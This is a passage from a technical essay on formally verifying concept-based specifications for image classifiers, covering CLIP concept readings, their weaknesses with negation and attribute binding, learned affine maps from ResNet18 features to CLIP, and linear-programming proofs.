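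Canizales and colleagues subtract averages from image embeddings and concept directions to remove the shared component. They take this procedure, called mean-centring, from Bhalla and colleagues (2024), and scale the results to length 1. They compute the image average, μ, over about 20,000 RIVAL10 images or 27,000 EuroSAT satellite images, depending on the dataset. For the text average, ν, they use the 13,000 or so most frequent words in the captions of MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

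In the toy space, the average of the two pictures is (4, 0.5, 0.5). After centring, the picture of ears is (0, −0.5, 0.5), and its product with D is −0.4 − 0.48 = −0.88. Centring the images alone therefore puts ears first. Centring the concept directions has less effect on a comparison, because subtracting ν from both doesn't change the difference between them until they are rescaled. It matters more when someone interprets a single reading by its sign, as Canizales and colleagues do.

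Centring also changes the meaning of wheels > ears, which now holds when the image exceeds the average image by more in wheels than in ears. As with the sign of a single centred reading, the result depends on the collection of images used to compute μ. The values of r · D add up to zero over that collection, so no strength predicate can hold for every image in it. The collection should therefore be broad and should be named in the specification.

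Centring adds almost no work for a solver. The condition becomes z · D > μ · D, with D now built from the centred directions, and this is still a linear inequality with a constant right-hand side. However, if the image embeddings are scaled to length 1 before the subtraction, the right-hand side gains a factor ‖z‖, and the inequality is no longer linear. Mangal and colleagues' definition has no centring step, so their readings include whatever constants the shared component produces.

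Some independent evidence suggests that raw text directions work poorly as a set. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) compute an image's readings on a large vocabulary of concepts, do the same for each class name, and choose the class whose readings have the largest dot product with the image's. They start with raw text embeddings as the concept directions and adjust them during training. When they held the directions very close to the raw embeddings, accuracy on the 80 training classes of a 100-class ImageNet subset was 37.7%. At their default setting it was 69.9%, close to the 70.6% that the same CLIP model reaches without concepts.

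A component common to all the text embeddings could explain the low figure. If every direction contains the same vector m, each concept adds the product (z · m)(t · m) to the score of a class with name embedding t. The image affects only the first factor, which is the same for every class. Summed over thousands of concepts, these terms rank the classes largely by how close their names are to m, regardless of the image. But adjusting the directions also carries a risk. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave much more weight to reproducing CLIP's predictions, accuracy stayed high but concepts unrelated to the image began to appear in the explanations.

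### "Not" in a caption

Centring can correct a constant offset, but it can't restore a distinction that the text encoder fails to make. The clearest example is the distinction between a phrase and its negation. This is a problem for an engineer who wants to require that the classifier recognise every stop sign not covered by snow, and who writes captions that say so.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark that measures how well models handle captions that contain negation. In one of its two tasks, the model has to give the correct caption out of four the highest similarity to an image. The captions follow three patterns: "this image includes A", "this image does not include B", and "this image includes A but not B". A language model then rewords them to sound natural. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

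On VOC2007, a set of photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object, CLIP chose the right caption in 82% of cases when that caption was a plain affirmation, but in only 3% when it was a negation. The second figure is far below chance, so the errors are systematic. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models tended to pick captions that deny an object which is plainly there. This would happen if the word "not" had little effect. A picture of a dog would then match "does not include a dog" better than "does not include a cat", because only the first caption mentions something in the picture.

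They also looked at the text embeddings directly, by writing 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each object and projecting the embeddings onto a plane. With CLIP, the two groups overlapped. A concept direction is the average of such a group, so the directions for "dog" and "no dog" would probably be close together. A text-only sentence encoder separated the groups cleanly, so the captions themselves don't explain the overlap. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negation, also separated them, but it placed the negated captions for different objects almost on top of each other, so its directions for "no dog" and "no cat" would be nearly the same.

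For the snow requirement, the caption approach leads to a formula like

stop sign not covered by snow > stop sign covered by snow ⟹ predict(stop sign)

If the two directions nearly coincide, their difference D is small and comes mostly from incidental differences in wording. The premise then sorts the images more or less arbitrarily, so a proof of the formula would be worthless, though a solver could still find one.

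Putting the negation in the logic avoids this. In

(stop sign > speed-limit sign) ∧ ¬(snow-covered stop sign > clean stop sign) ⟹ predict(stop sign)

the symbol ¬ reverses a truth value after the readings have been compared, so the text encoder never receives the word "not". The price is that the engineer has to find a positive name for the opposite. "Clean" will do for a sign, although the standard templates would then produce "a photo of a dirty clean stop sign", so the captions need to be written for the purpose. For "a street with no pedestrians" there is no obvious opposite. The formula ¬(pedestrian > bicycle) is easy to write, but it only means that pedestrians don't read more strongly than bicycles, and it can be true of a street with plenty of both.

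Mangal and colleagues expect concept readings to improve as developers train bigger models on more data. However, Alhamoud and colleagues compared CLIP versions with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters and found that the larger ones handled negation no better. Two newer models, SigLIP and AIMV2, did no better either. CLIP did improve after further training on about 70 million captions with negations, which they generated for some 10 million images. Its accuracy on the four-caption task for COCO photographs rose from 39.2% to 54.4%, though it still chose the wrong caption almost half the time. An engineer who switches to the retrained model also has to fit the learned map again and repeat the validation.

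### "And", and which property belongs to which object

The effect of a combined concept such as "wheels and metallic", which Mangal and colleagues propose, depends on where CLIP's text encoder places the caption. Suppose it lands halfway between the two concepts, so that its direction is w + m, where w and m are the directions for wheels and metallic, both of length 1. The reading is then

(cos(z, w) + cos(z, m)) / ‖w + m‖

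With the combined direction w + m, an image with readings of 0.30 for wheels and 0.10 for metallic gets the same result as an image with 0.20 for both. A high reading for wheels makes up for a low one for metallic, although "and" requires both. If the caption "wheels or metallic" has the same direction, "and" and "or" become interchangeable. The combined concept would also have an unfair advantage in comparisons. If w and m have a similarity of 0.5, ‖w + m‖ is about 1.73 and both images get a reading of 0.23, which is higher than a single concept at 0.20. The logical ∧ avoids these problems as long as the lists of rival concepts don't make the two conditions contradict each other.

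So far it has been safer to put connectives in the logic, but this changes when a requirement depends on which property belongs to which object (attribute binding). For example, a classifier might be required never to choose "go" when the traffic light is red. One street has a red traffic light and a green shop sign, and another has a green traffic light and a red shop sign. An engineer who uses the separate concepts *red*, *green*, *traffic light* and *shop sign* will find all four in both streets. Con_spec evaluates each reading on the whole image and cannot refer to an object within it. If the readings only measure whether each concept is present, no combination of ∧, ∨ and ¬ can tell the streets apart.

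The pairing has to go into the caption, for example as

red traffic light > green traffic light ⟹ ¬predict(go)

and this works only if CLIP represents the pairing. The evidence is discouraging. Alhamoud and colleagues suspect that CLIP treats a caption much like a bag of words, in which case a red shop sign could raise the reading for "red traffic light". Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, show six pairs of captions in which the wrong caption scores higher than the right one in five cases. They chose these pairs to illustrate the problem, so the ratio isn't an error rate. They also list several benchmarks that other researchers built to measure such failures, including one named ARO, after attributes, relationships and order.

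Spatial relations raise the same difficulty. "A pedestrian in front of a car" and "a car in front of a pedestrian" contain the same words, but only the first calls for braking. A formula over *pedestrian* and *car* leaves out the relation, and a caption that includes it relies on CLIP to distinguish spatial relations, which it has a poor record of doing. The snow requirement also contains a relation. A photograph of a clean stop sign in a snowy field contains both a stop sign and snow, so the formula is useful only if "snow-covered stop sign" scores lower than "clean stop sign" on that image. An engineer should test this comparison on photographs of both kinds before relying on it in a proof.

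### Whether a better embedding space could exist

Kang and colleagues argue that training can't remove these failures as long as a model compares one image vector with one text vector by cosine similarity. They state four conditions for an ideal space. It should match images with the objects they show, bind attributes to objects, represent positions and relations, and represent negation. In the abstract, they claim that no space can meet any two of these conditions, but in the body of the paper they argue that a space that meets the first can't meet any of the others.

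The negation condition illustrates the difficulty. Reversing the vector for "dog" to represent "not a dog" meets one of Kang and colleagues' requirements, that the two captions be as far apart as possible, but fails another. Two negated captions must also be more similar to each other than the plain captions are, since "not a dog" and "not a cat" are both true of most pictures. Reversing both vectors leaves their similarity unchanged, because (−x) · (−y) = x · y.

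For binding, the argument begins with a picture that shows two objects. Let a and b be the embeddings of pictures that show each object alone. Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector v that is as close as possible to a and b and as far as possible from all other objects, which means making

v · a + v · b − (the sum of v · o over every other object o)

as large as it can be. If S is the sum of all the object embeddings, including a and b, this expression equals v · (2a + 2b − S). Kang and colleagues assume that S is roughly zero, because random vectors in many dimensions tend to cancel. The best v then points along a + b. In other words, the embedding of a picture with two objects is the sum of the two embeddings, up to length.

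It is easy to see why sums are bad for binding. If colours are added in the same way as objects, then

(cube + red) + (ball + blue) = (cube + blue) + (ball + red)

and a red cube with a blue ball gets exactly the same embedding as a blue cube with a red ball.

Two steps in this argument are questionable. The first is the assumption that S is roughly zero. CLIP's image embeddings lie in a cone, so they do not cancel. The assumption fits mean-centred embeddings much better, since centring makes their sum zero.

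The second problem is more serious. The first condition only requires a picture to be closer to the objects it shows than to other objects, but the argument assumes that the match must be the best possible, which leaves no room for anything else in the vector. For example, if cube, ball and cone are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a red cube with a blue ball could be (0.7, 0.7, 0.1), and the picture with the colours swapped could be (0.7, 0.7, −0.1). Both are much closer to cube and ball than to cone. Their cosine similarity is about 0.98 rather than 1, so they also meet the paper's condition on swapped attributes, which only requires them to differ. The inequalities as stated are therefore compatible. The argument does give a reason to expect that a model trained hard to match objects would leave little room for their properties, but the case against trusting CLIP on binding rests mainly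 on the measured failures.

As a remedy, Kang and colleagues compute a table of cosine similarities between every word of the caption and every patch of the image, and train a small two-layer network to turn the table into a score. They report consistent gains over CLIP-like models on several benchmarks. Another option is to extract the concepts from a generative model's description of the image. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* reports competitive concept accuracy for this approach after the model has been trained for the task.

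Either method could supply concept readings for a finite set of test images, but neither fits the proofs of Mangal and colleagues, which require a strength predicate to be a linear inequality in one vector. The score from the table is not linear, and the classifier's 512 features have no separate entries for image patches. With the generative model, the solver would also have to handle the text generator. An engineer who wants such proofs therefore has to use single directions and choose concepts for which a single direction is good enough.

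## The learned map from a classifier's features to CLIP

Direct readings come from CLIP's own image encoder, but the classifier under test is a ResNet18 with its own features. Mangal and colleagues connect the two networks with an affine function, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The function estimates CLIP's embedding of an image from the ResNet18's 512 features for that image, and the mapped readings come from this estimate.

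Without the map, a verifier checking predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears would have to follow the same pixels through the whole ResNet18 to get the prediction and through CLIP's image encoder to get direct readings of the concepts. That encoder is a vision transformer with roughly 80 million parameters. Transformers in the 2025 verification competition had only two or three layers, so this check is far out of reach.

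The learned map makes CLIP's embedding z a function of the classifier's feature vector w. Without it, analysing only the last stage of each network doesn't help, because nothing relates w to z once the pixels are left out. The verifier could pair the features of a truck with the CLIP embedding of a dog and report a counterexample.

### A regression between two feature spaces

The map has the form ẑ = Mw + d, where ẑ is the estimate of z. To fit it, one runs both encoders on N training images and chooses the M and d that minimise the average squared error:

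(1/N) Σ ‖M w(x) + d − z(x)‖²

This amounts to 512 separate linear regressions on the same features, one for each entry of CLIP's embedding. The training needs no labels because CLIP's embeddings are the targets. For the ResNet18, M has 512 × 512 = 262,144 entries and d has another 512.

Moayeri and colleagues, who introduced this kind of map, studied 27 models. Nineteen were trained only on ImageNet: ordinary ResNets, ResNets trained to resist adversarial examples, vision transformers, and self-supervised versions of both architectures, which learn without class labels. The other eight were CLIP models trained on various collections of captioned images. They fitted the maps between these models on ImageNet's training images and scored them on its test images.

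R² measures the share of the variation in the target model's features that the map predicts. A perfect map scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. R² exceeded 0.6 in many cases. To measure retained accuracy, the source model's encoder processes each image, the map converts its features, and the target model's head picks the class. Retained accuracy is the resulting accuracy divided by the target model's normal accuracy. By this measure, many ImageNet models aligned well with CLIP, although CLIP had learned from different images and their captions.

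However, retained accuracy is only a loose test of whether a map reproduces the target's features, because a map can evidently score well by carrying useful class information. Moayeri and colleagues report that supervised vision transformers achieved even better accuracy when the other models' heads classified the transformers' mapped features, which they attribute to richer features.

Most of the poor alignments were in maps from CLIP to other models. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's relatively short embeddings, because it is harder to predict many numbers from few by regression. They suspect the same problem affects vision transformers with fewer features than CLIP. The ResNet18 and the CLIP model used for verification, ViT-B/16, both have 512 features, so the map from ResNet18 to CLIP avoids the worst case.

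Moayeri and colleagues chose a linear map partly because a more flexible function might change the meaning of the features it converts. They attribute its good fit to different models storing information in similar ways. They also reduced each feature space to its 40 main principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the features vary most, and fitted maps between those. The leading components matched almost one to one and in the same order among the CLIP models and among ResNets trained in similar ways, but not among supervised vision transformers. The good linear fit is an empirical regularity on ImageNet photographs, and no theorem guarantees it for a new classifier or a new kind of image.

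They also tried training the map directly for classification, so that mapped images would land near the caption for their class. This version did about 5% better on tasks related to ImageNet and about 11% worse on unrelated ones, such as recognising textures and shapes. A map trained this way can discard information that doesn't help separate the training classes, so the regression is the safer choice for detecting concepts such as wheels and ears.

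### The map from ResNet18 to CLIP

Mangal and colleagues trained their map by gradient descent for 50 passes over the RIVAL10 training images. On the test images, it reached an R² of 0.786, which they describe as high, and a mean squared error of 0.963, which they describe as low.

The error of 0.963 is almost certainly the average squared error per entry of the embedding, in rescaled units, although neither Moayeri and colleagues nor Mangal and colleagues say so explicitly. The squared error for a whole vector would be 512 times as large, about 493. R² equals 1 minus the error divided by the variance of the target, so an error of 0.963 and an R² of 0.786 imply a variance of 0.963 / 0.214 = 4.5. Moayeri and colleagues rescale the entries of the features to exactly this variance before training, and Mangal and colleagues follow their procedure. The rescaling does not affect concept readings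 if it multiplies all of CLIP's entries by one factor, because cosine similarity does not depend on vector length.

The fit is also looser than a reader may assume from 0.786, because the typical error in an entry is √0.214, or about 46%, of that entry's standard deviation.

Mangal and colleagues use the term faithful alignment for a map that reproduces CLIP's embedding exactly for every image, so that direct and mapped readings always agree. Their map has an R² below 1, so it is not faithful in this sense. For two photographs they show, the errors are large enough to change a classification. The first shows a plane, which CLIP labels correctly but the ResNet18 labels a ship. When CLIP's caption-based head receives the mapped vector instead of CLIP's own embedding, it also labels the plane a ship. The second shows a ship, which CLIP labels correctly but the ResNet18 labels a frog. Given the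 mapped vector, CLIP's head also labels it a frog.

Strictly, these images refute faithfulness only for this one map. The formal definition requires that some suitable map exist, and a more flexible one might handle both photographs. Ruling out every map would require two images with identical classifier features but different CLIP embeddings.

The failure is partly useful, because for both photographs the mapped vector keeps the classifier's mistake. A right-reasons check is supposed to examine what this particular classifier represents. If alignment were faithful, the ResNet18's mapped readings would be the same as those of any other faithfully aligned classifier, so they could show nothing specific to the ResNet18.

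### A strength predicate becomes one linear test

The map makes proofs cheap because a strength predicate on mapped readings is a single linear inequality in the classifier's features. Let u₁ and u₂ be the directions for wheels and ears, each scaled to length 1, and let D = u₁ − u₂. As with direct readings, the length of the image vector cancels, so wheels > ears is true exactly when ẑ · D > 0. Substituting ẑ = Mw + d gives

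a · w + b > 0, with a = MᵀD and b = d · D

Here Mᵀ is the matrix M with rows and columns exchanged, so the coefficient of feature i is aᵢ = M₁ᵢD₁ + M₂ᵢD₂ + … + M₅₁₂,ᵢD₅₁₂. Once the map and the captions are fixed, a and b are known, and the test no longer involves CLIP's image encoder or text encoder.

In a toy version with two features and a two-dimensional CLIP space, let the map be

- ẑ₁ = w₁
- ẑ₂ = 0.5w₁ + w₂ + 0.5

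and let the directions be (0.8, 0.6) for wheels and (0, 1) for ears. Then D = (0.8, −0.4), and the test works out as 0.6w₁ − 0.4w₂ − 0.2 > 0. For the features (1, 0.5), its left side is 0.2, so wheels wins. The long way round gives the same answer: the mapped vector is (1, 1.5), and its products with the two directions are 1.7 and 1.5.

Repeating this for all 18 RIVAL10 concepts effectively gives the classifier a second linear head. The original head computes ten class scores from w, and the new one computes 18 concept scores, (Mᵀuₖ) · w + d · uₖ for concept k. A specification such as predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears relates the order of the class scores to the order of the concept scores, so it involves only a few linear inequalities in the 512 entries of w.

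The simplification works only for conditions that compare two readings of the same image, because the length ‖ẑ‖ then cancels. A condition such as "the wheels reading is above 0.25" becomes ẑ · u₁ > 0.25‖ẑ‖, which still contains ‖ẑ‖, the square root of a sum of squares. The simplification also requires the map to be affine. A small neural network might fit CLIP's embeddings better, but the solver would then have to handle its non-linear steps too.

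### Errors along one direction

Write e for the map's error on an image, so that ẑ = z + e. The comparison becomes

ẑ · D = z · D + e · D

The first term on the right, z · D, determines the direct comparison, and the second, e · D, is the error the map adds. The two comparisons disagree when e · D has the opposite sign to z · D and a larger magnitude. Only the component of the error along D matters, so a small error in that direction can reverse the comparison when z · D is close to zero, while a large error perpendicular to D has no effect.

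R² and mean squared error average over all 512 entries, so they may not reveal a large error along D, the direction that a specification about wheels and ears depends on. Suppose the embedding varies equally along 512 perpendicular directions, one of which is D. A map with an R² of 0 along D and 0.7875 along each of the others would still have an overall R² of 0.786.

The figures also average over all ten classes, whereas a specification about trucks concerns only images classified as trucks. Much of the variation among RIVAL10 photographs comes from differences between classes. If, hypothetically, 80% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings lay between classes, a map that identified an image's class and returned that class's average embedding would score an R² of 0.8. It would score higher than the published map even though it gave every truck the same embedding.

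An engineer can easily compute a better statistic by running both encoders on held-out images the classifier labels as trucks and comparing ẑ · D with z · D for each pair of concepts. This shows how often the signs disagree, how large the errors are, and what R² is along D within the class, and it requires no concept labels. Concepts with similar directions, such as *ears* and *floppy ears*, need special care. Their D is short because the two directions mostly cancel, and what remains may be a detail that the map predicts badly.

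Mangal and colleagues instead validate the mapped readings directly, using the satisfaction test on class-typical predicates, since any readings need validation anyway. The rates for trucks and cars follow much the same pattern as those for direct readings. The test checks the right quantity, the sign of ẑ · D on images of the class, but the class-average map would also do well on it, as would any reading that reflects only the class.

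### What the classifier has discarded

If the features contain no information about z · D, the map gives no sign of this. Least squares predicts the average value of z · D for every image. If that average is positive for wheels and ears, the predicate wheels > ears is true for every image, and a solver can prove it over any scope the engineer chooses. With partial information, the prediction falls between the true value and the average, which favours whichever concept scores higher on average across the training images.

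Moayeri and colleagues' experiments contain a likely example. They classified images by comparing mapped features with captions for classes that the models had never learned. This often worked well, and self-supervised vision transformers reached 85% on a task with 17 broad categories. But most models were only slightly better than chance at recognising digits, whether handwritten or on buildings. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent what distinguishes one digit from another, since this would be of little use for ImageNet.

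This matters for the stop-sign rule because speed-limit signs differ from each other mainly in their digits. If an engineer built a sign classifier the way the RIVAL10 researchers built the ResNet18, by keeping an encoder trained on ImageNet and retraining only the head, the features could lack most of the information about the digits before anyone fits a map. CLIP's embedding space also contributes to the poor result, since the full CLIP model struggled with handwritten digits too.

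Mapped readings are occasionally better than direct ones. In a small test with one plain patch for each of eleven colours, most of the ImageNet models identified the colours more accurately than CLIP did. They seem to keep colour information that CLIP's encoder handles badly. On RIVAL10 photographs, however, mapped readings predicted colours less reliably than any other attributes, so success on plain patches doesn't indicate how well a concept will be predicted in a cluttered picture.

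### Wheels without a wheel feature

Least squares uses any feature that helps to predict CLIP's embedding. Suppose a classifier has a single feature, equal to 1 for trucks and 0 for animals, and nothing that responds to wheels. Let z · D be 0.04 for trucks with visible wheels and −0.01 for trucks photographed so that the wheels are hidden, and let 90% of the training trucks show their wheels (again invented numbers). The map can give all trucks only one value, and the best one is

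0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × (−0.01) = 0.035

So wheels > ears holds for every truck, including those whose wheels aren't visible. The predicate only indicates that the truck feature is present. A proof of predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears would be correct, but we couldn't conclude anything about wheels from it.

The published map runs some risk of this. The ResNet18's encoder learned to separate ImageNet's classes, and the map's training images come from only ten classes, of which only trucks and cars typically have wheels. In those images, looking like a truck or car is an excellent predictor of whatever CLIP encodes about wheels. Fitting the map on a broader collection would weaken such correlations. This would take a modest amount of data, since Moayeri and colleagues found that about a fifth of ImageNet's training images, or the images from about a third of its classes, were enough for a reliable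 map to another network.

Their own check of concept readings leaves the question open. They mapped features from a ResNet-50 to CLIP and used the readings to predict 28 RIVAL10 attributes, a longer list that includes colours. The average AUROC was 0.8. This is the probability that a random image with the attribute gets a higher reading than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. Parts of objects scored best, some close to perfect. But nearly all photographs with wheels show vehicles, and most of those without show something else, so a reading that only recognised vehicles would also score highly on wheels. A linear classifier using only the 28 readings predicted the class correctly 93.8% of the time, close to the 94.5% it reached with the human labels. This confirms that the readings contain class information, but not that each one measures the concept it is named after.

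The ResNet18's prediction depends only on the differences between the ten class scores its head computes, which vary along at most nine directions in the 512-dimensional feature space. Moving w along any of the other 503 directions does not change the prediction. The coefficient vector a for wheels > ears can have a component in each of these subspaces. If a lies entirely in the 503-dimensional one, the reading can change from wheels to ears while the prediction stays the same, so the features contain information about wheels that the head does not use. If a lies entirely in the nine-dimensional one, the predicate is a function of the score differences and mostly restates the prediction. An engineer who has M, D and the head's weights can compute the two components in a fraction of a second.

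Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) later made a similar criticism of whole-image features in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. They argue that mapping all of a classifier's features to CLIP describes what is visible in the picture, which can differ from what drives the prediction. In their example, a classifier correctly recognises a cat, but the phrase closest to the mapped features is "cushions".

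Their method, TEXTER, uses the same kind of affine map but changes its input. It first finds the six internal units that contribute most to the predicted class. In the full version, these are units of a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses the features so that only a few units are active at a time. TEXTER then generates an artificial image that strongly activates those six units, runs the classifier's encoder on it and maps the result to CLIP. For the cat, the closest phrase becomes "whisker spots".

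Yamauchi and colleagues compare the methods by locating the image region that each phrase refers to, deleting it step by step and tracking the predicted class's score. A lower average score means that the region mattered more. On photographs that may contain several objects, the average for a ResNet-50 was 0.308 with phrases the ordinary map chose from whole-image features, 0.300 with random phrases about the predicted class and 0.280 with TEXTER. For a ResNet-18, the figures were 0.274, 0.278 and 0.246. The ordinary map's phrases therefore located evidence for the prediction about as well as random ones. The gaps are small, and Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the evidence sits in a region that can be masked. Still, the results fit the view that mapped readings describe the scene as a whole. TEXTER could not replace the map in a proof, because its artificial image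 comes from a long optimisation that linear inequalities cannot describe.

### Mapping to CLIP and back

Some methods need a second map, from CLIP's space back to the classifier's. Canizales and colleagues test a prediction by erasing a concept from the mapped vector. The classifier's head only accepts the classifier's own features, so they have to convert the edited vector back.

The researchers tried two ways to map CLIP's embeddings back to the classifier's features. The first computes the pseudoinverse of the matrix M, the closest thing M has to an inverse. The second fits a new least-squares map that predicts the classifier's features from CLIP's embeddings. To compare the two, they trained detectors for individual concepts on labelled examples in the classifier's feature space, as Kim and colleagues did. A detector should output about 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

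On images with wheels, the wheels detector initially gave about 0.92. Erasing wheels in CLIP's space and mapping back with the pseudoinverse raised this to 10.6, probably because the pseudoinverse magnifies the directions that M shrinks, and edited vectors have components along those directions that ordinary images lack. The fitted return map gave a more sensible 0.79, and Canizales and colleagues adopted it. But erasing ears from the same images gave 0.84, only 0.05 higher than erasing wheels, so most of what the detector responds to survived the removal of CLIP's wheels direction. The detector may rely partly on other features that occur with wheels.

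They then ran three sanity checks. A concept's detector value should survive the round trip, erasing the concept should lower it, and erasing an unrelated concept should leave it mostly unchanged. The detectors for wings and horns gave these values:

| Classifier | Detector | Original features | After round trip | Wings erased | Horns erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | wings | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0.06 |
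| Zero-shot CLIP | horns | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| ResNet18 | wings | 0.11 | 0.18 | −0.27 | 0.14 |
| ResNet18 | horns | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| VGG19 | wings | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| VGG19 | horns | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

According to the caption, the test images show wings and no horns, but the horns detector gives the higher value in every case, so the description is probably reversed. The checks compare values before and after each step, so they work either way.

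Canizales and colleagues report that all the checks hold, but the tolerances are generous, allowing a round-trip change of up to 65% of the original value for zero-shot CLIP and the ResNet18. VGG19, an older convolutional network, does clearly worse, and its horns value falls by more than half. Canizales and colleagues attribute this to its 4,096 features, which the map compresses into 512 numbers. Mapping back then requires predicting many numbers from few, which Moayeri and colleagues had found difficult. Part of the loss must have another cause, because the horns value also falls by a third for zero-shot CLIP, whose encoder is CLIP's own.

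Of the three checks, erasing the concept itself best tests whether the map preserves meaning. Any invertible matrix would pass the round-trip check perfectly, even one that sent the classifier's wheel features to CLIP's direction for ears, because its inverse would undo the error. If erasing CLIP's horns direction lowers the value of a horns detector trained separately on labelled images, the map has connected the two to some degree. For the ResNet18, that erasure lowered the detector's value from 0.65 to 0.42, about two-thirds of the original.

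## Proving a concept property with linear programming

Given the learned map, a specification such as predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears depends on an image only through the classifier's 512 features. Mangal and colleagues prove this, then use a solver for the remaining problem over those features.

### From images to feature vectors

Let f be a classifier with encoder f_enc and head f_head, let rep be the mapped readings and let B be an input scope. Write f_enc(B) for the set of feature vectors that the encoder produces from the images in B, and rep′ for the same readings computed from a feature vector instead of an image. By Theorem 1 of the paper, for every Con_spec formula e,

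(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if and only if (f_head, rep′, f_enc(B)) ⊨ e

The proof is by induction on the structure of e. The head receives only the feature vector, so predict(x, c) has the same truth value for an image and for its feature vector. The same is true of every strength predicate, because a mapped reading is also a function of the feature vector. The truth value of a formula built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so e is true of an image exactly when it is true of the image's feature vector. Since f_enc(B) is the set of feature vectors of the images in B, e holds throughout B exactly when it holds throughout f_enc(B).

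The map and the head need not be linear, and the network can be split into encoder and head at any layer. The argument works only with mapped readings, because two images with identical classifier features could still have different direct readings.

The theorem is hard to apply directly because nobody can write down f_enc(B) for a set of photographs. Mangal and colleagues instead choose a box in feature space, with a lower and an upper bound for each feature, and define B as the set of all images whose feature vectors fall in the box. A proof for the whole box covers every image in B, and anyone can check whether an image belongs to B by running the encoder on it. However, B may not include the images an engineer cares about. A counterexample may also be a vector that no image produces, as with the earlier toy head.

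### The encoding

To prove predict(c) ⟹ con₁ > con₂, the solver looks for a counterexample, a feature vector w in the box that the head assigns to class c although con₂ has the higher reading. It has to satisfy four sets of conditions:

1. lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each of the 512 features
2. (A_c − A_k) · w + (β_c − β_k) ≥ 0 for each of the nine other classes k
3. ẑ = Mw + d
4. (ẑ · q₂)/‖ẑ‖ > (ẑ · q₁)/‖ẑ‖

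In the second line, A_k is the head's weight vector for class k and β_k is its bias, so the nine inequalities require class c to score at least as high as every other class. The third line is the learned map. The fourth line negates con₁ > con₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the concept directions scaled to length 1.

Only the fourth line is non-linear. The length ‖ẑ‖ cancels as before, leaving a linear program. If the program has no solution, the specification holds over the box.

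A yes-or-no answer doesn't tell an engineer how badly a specification fails, so Mangal and colleagues add a number ε to the fourth line,

ẑ · q₂ > ε + ẑ · q₁

and have the solver make ε as large as possible. The maximum is the violation measure. As a strength predicate on mapped readings has the form a · w + b > 0, the violation measure is simply the smallest value of a · w + b among the vectors that satisfy the first two lines, with its sign reversed. If it is positive there is a counterexample. If it is negative, the specification holds with that much to spare.

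When the measure is exactly zero, con₂ can equal con₁. This makes con₁ > con₂ false, but the strict inequality in the fourth line doesn't include ties. Solvers also round numbers, so it would be safer to count a specification as proved only when the measure is clearly below zero.

Cancelling ‖ẑ‖ also changes the units of ε, which becomes the length of ẑ times the difference between two cosine similarities. A long vector therefore produces a larger violation than a short one pointing the same way.

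Other Con_spec formulas can require more than one linear program. Take the specification for the five-class classifier that says a metallic thing with wheels should be a truck or a car:

(metallic > ears) ∧ (wheels > ears) ⟹ predict(truck) ∨ predict(car)

Ties aside, a counterexample satisfies both comparisons and gets the label cat, dog or bird. Each label gives a separate linear program, and the specification holds only if none of them has a solution. With many such alternatives, it is easier to have the solver select among them using variables that can only be 0 or 1. Mangal and colleagues use the solver SCIP, which can handle these integer programs, although the specifications they report need only ordinary linear programs.

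### A worked example with two features

Suppose a sign classifier has two features, with w₁ between 1 and 3 and w₂ between 0 and 2. The head answers "stop sign" when w₁ is at least w₂. The map and the captions give a reading for *octagonal* minus the reading for *round* of

2w₁ − w₂ − 0.5

and the specification is predict(stop sign) ⟹ octagonal > round.

The class constraint cuts one corner off the box and leaves a region with five corners. A linear expression always reaches its minimum over such a region at a corner, so it is enough to evaluate it there:

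| Corner (w₁, w₂) | 2w₁ − w₂ − 0.5 |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| (3, 0) | 5.5 |
| (3, 2) | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 |

The minimum is 0.5, so the specification holds for every vector in the box that the head labels "stop sign". The violation measure is −0.5. The class constraint is necessary because the corner it removes, (1, 2), has the value −0.5.

If w₁ can go as low as 0.2, the minimum moves to (0.2, 0.2), where the expression equals 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. This vector is a counterexample with a violation measure of 0.3.

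Going through the corners is hopeless with 512 features, since a box then has 2⁵¹² of them. But a proof can be short even when the list of corners isn't. For the first box, the identity

2w₁ − w₂ − 0.5 = (w₁ − w₂) + (w₁ − 1) + 0.5

settles the matter. The first bracket can't be negative because the class is "stop sign", and the second can't be negative because of the lower bound on w₁. The whole expression is therefore at least 0.5. For the wider box the same identity has w₁ − 0.2 in the second bracket and −0.3 at the end, so it no longer proves anything.

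### Why the proof needs a box

Mangal and colleagues found it too demanding to prove a specification for every possible input. For feature vectors, their encoding and Farkas's lemma are enough to derive exactly what such a proof would require. They do not give this derivation, which follows.

*Affine Disjunctive Invariant Generation with Farkas' Lemma* (Ke, Fu and colleagues, 2023) states Farkas' lemma for a list of linear inequalities that has at least one solution. Another linear inequality follows from the list if and only if we can build it by multiplying the listed inequalities by non-negative numbers, summing the results and adding a non-negative constant. The identity in the toy example is a proof of this kind.

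Without a box, the list consists of the nine class constraints. Write g_k = A_c − A_k for the difference between the weights of class c and class k, and h_k = β_c − β_k for the difference between their constants. The list has a solution as long as the head assigns at least one feature vector to class c. If con₁ > con₂ holds for every vector of that class, then a · w + b ≥ 0 follows from the list. By the lemma there must be nine numbers λ_k ≥ 0 with

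a = Σ λ_k g_k and b ≥ Σ λ_k h_k

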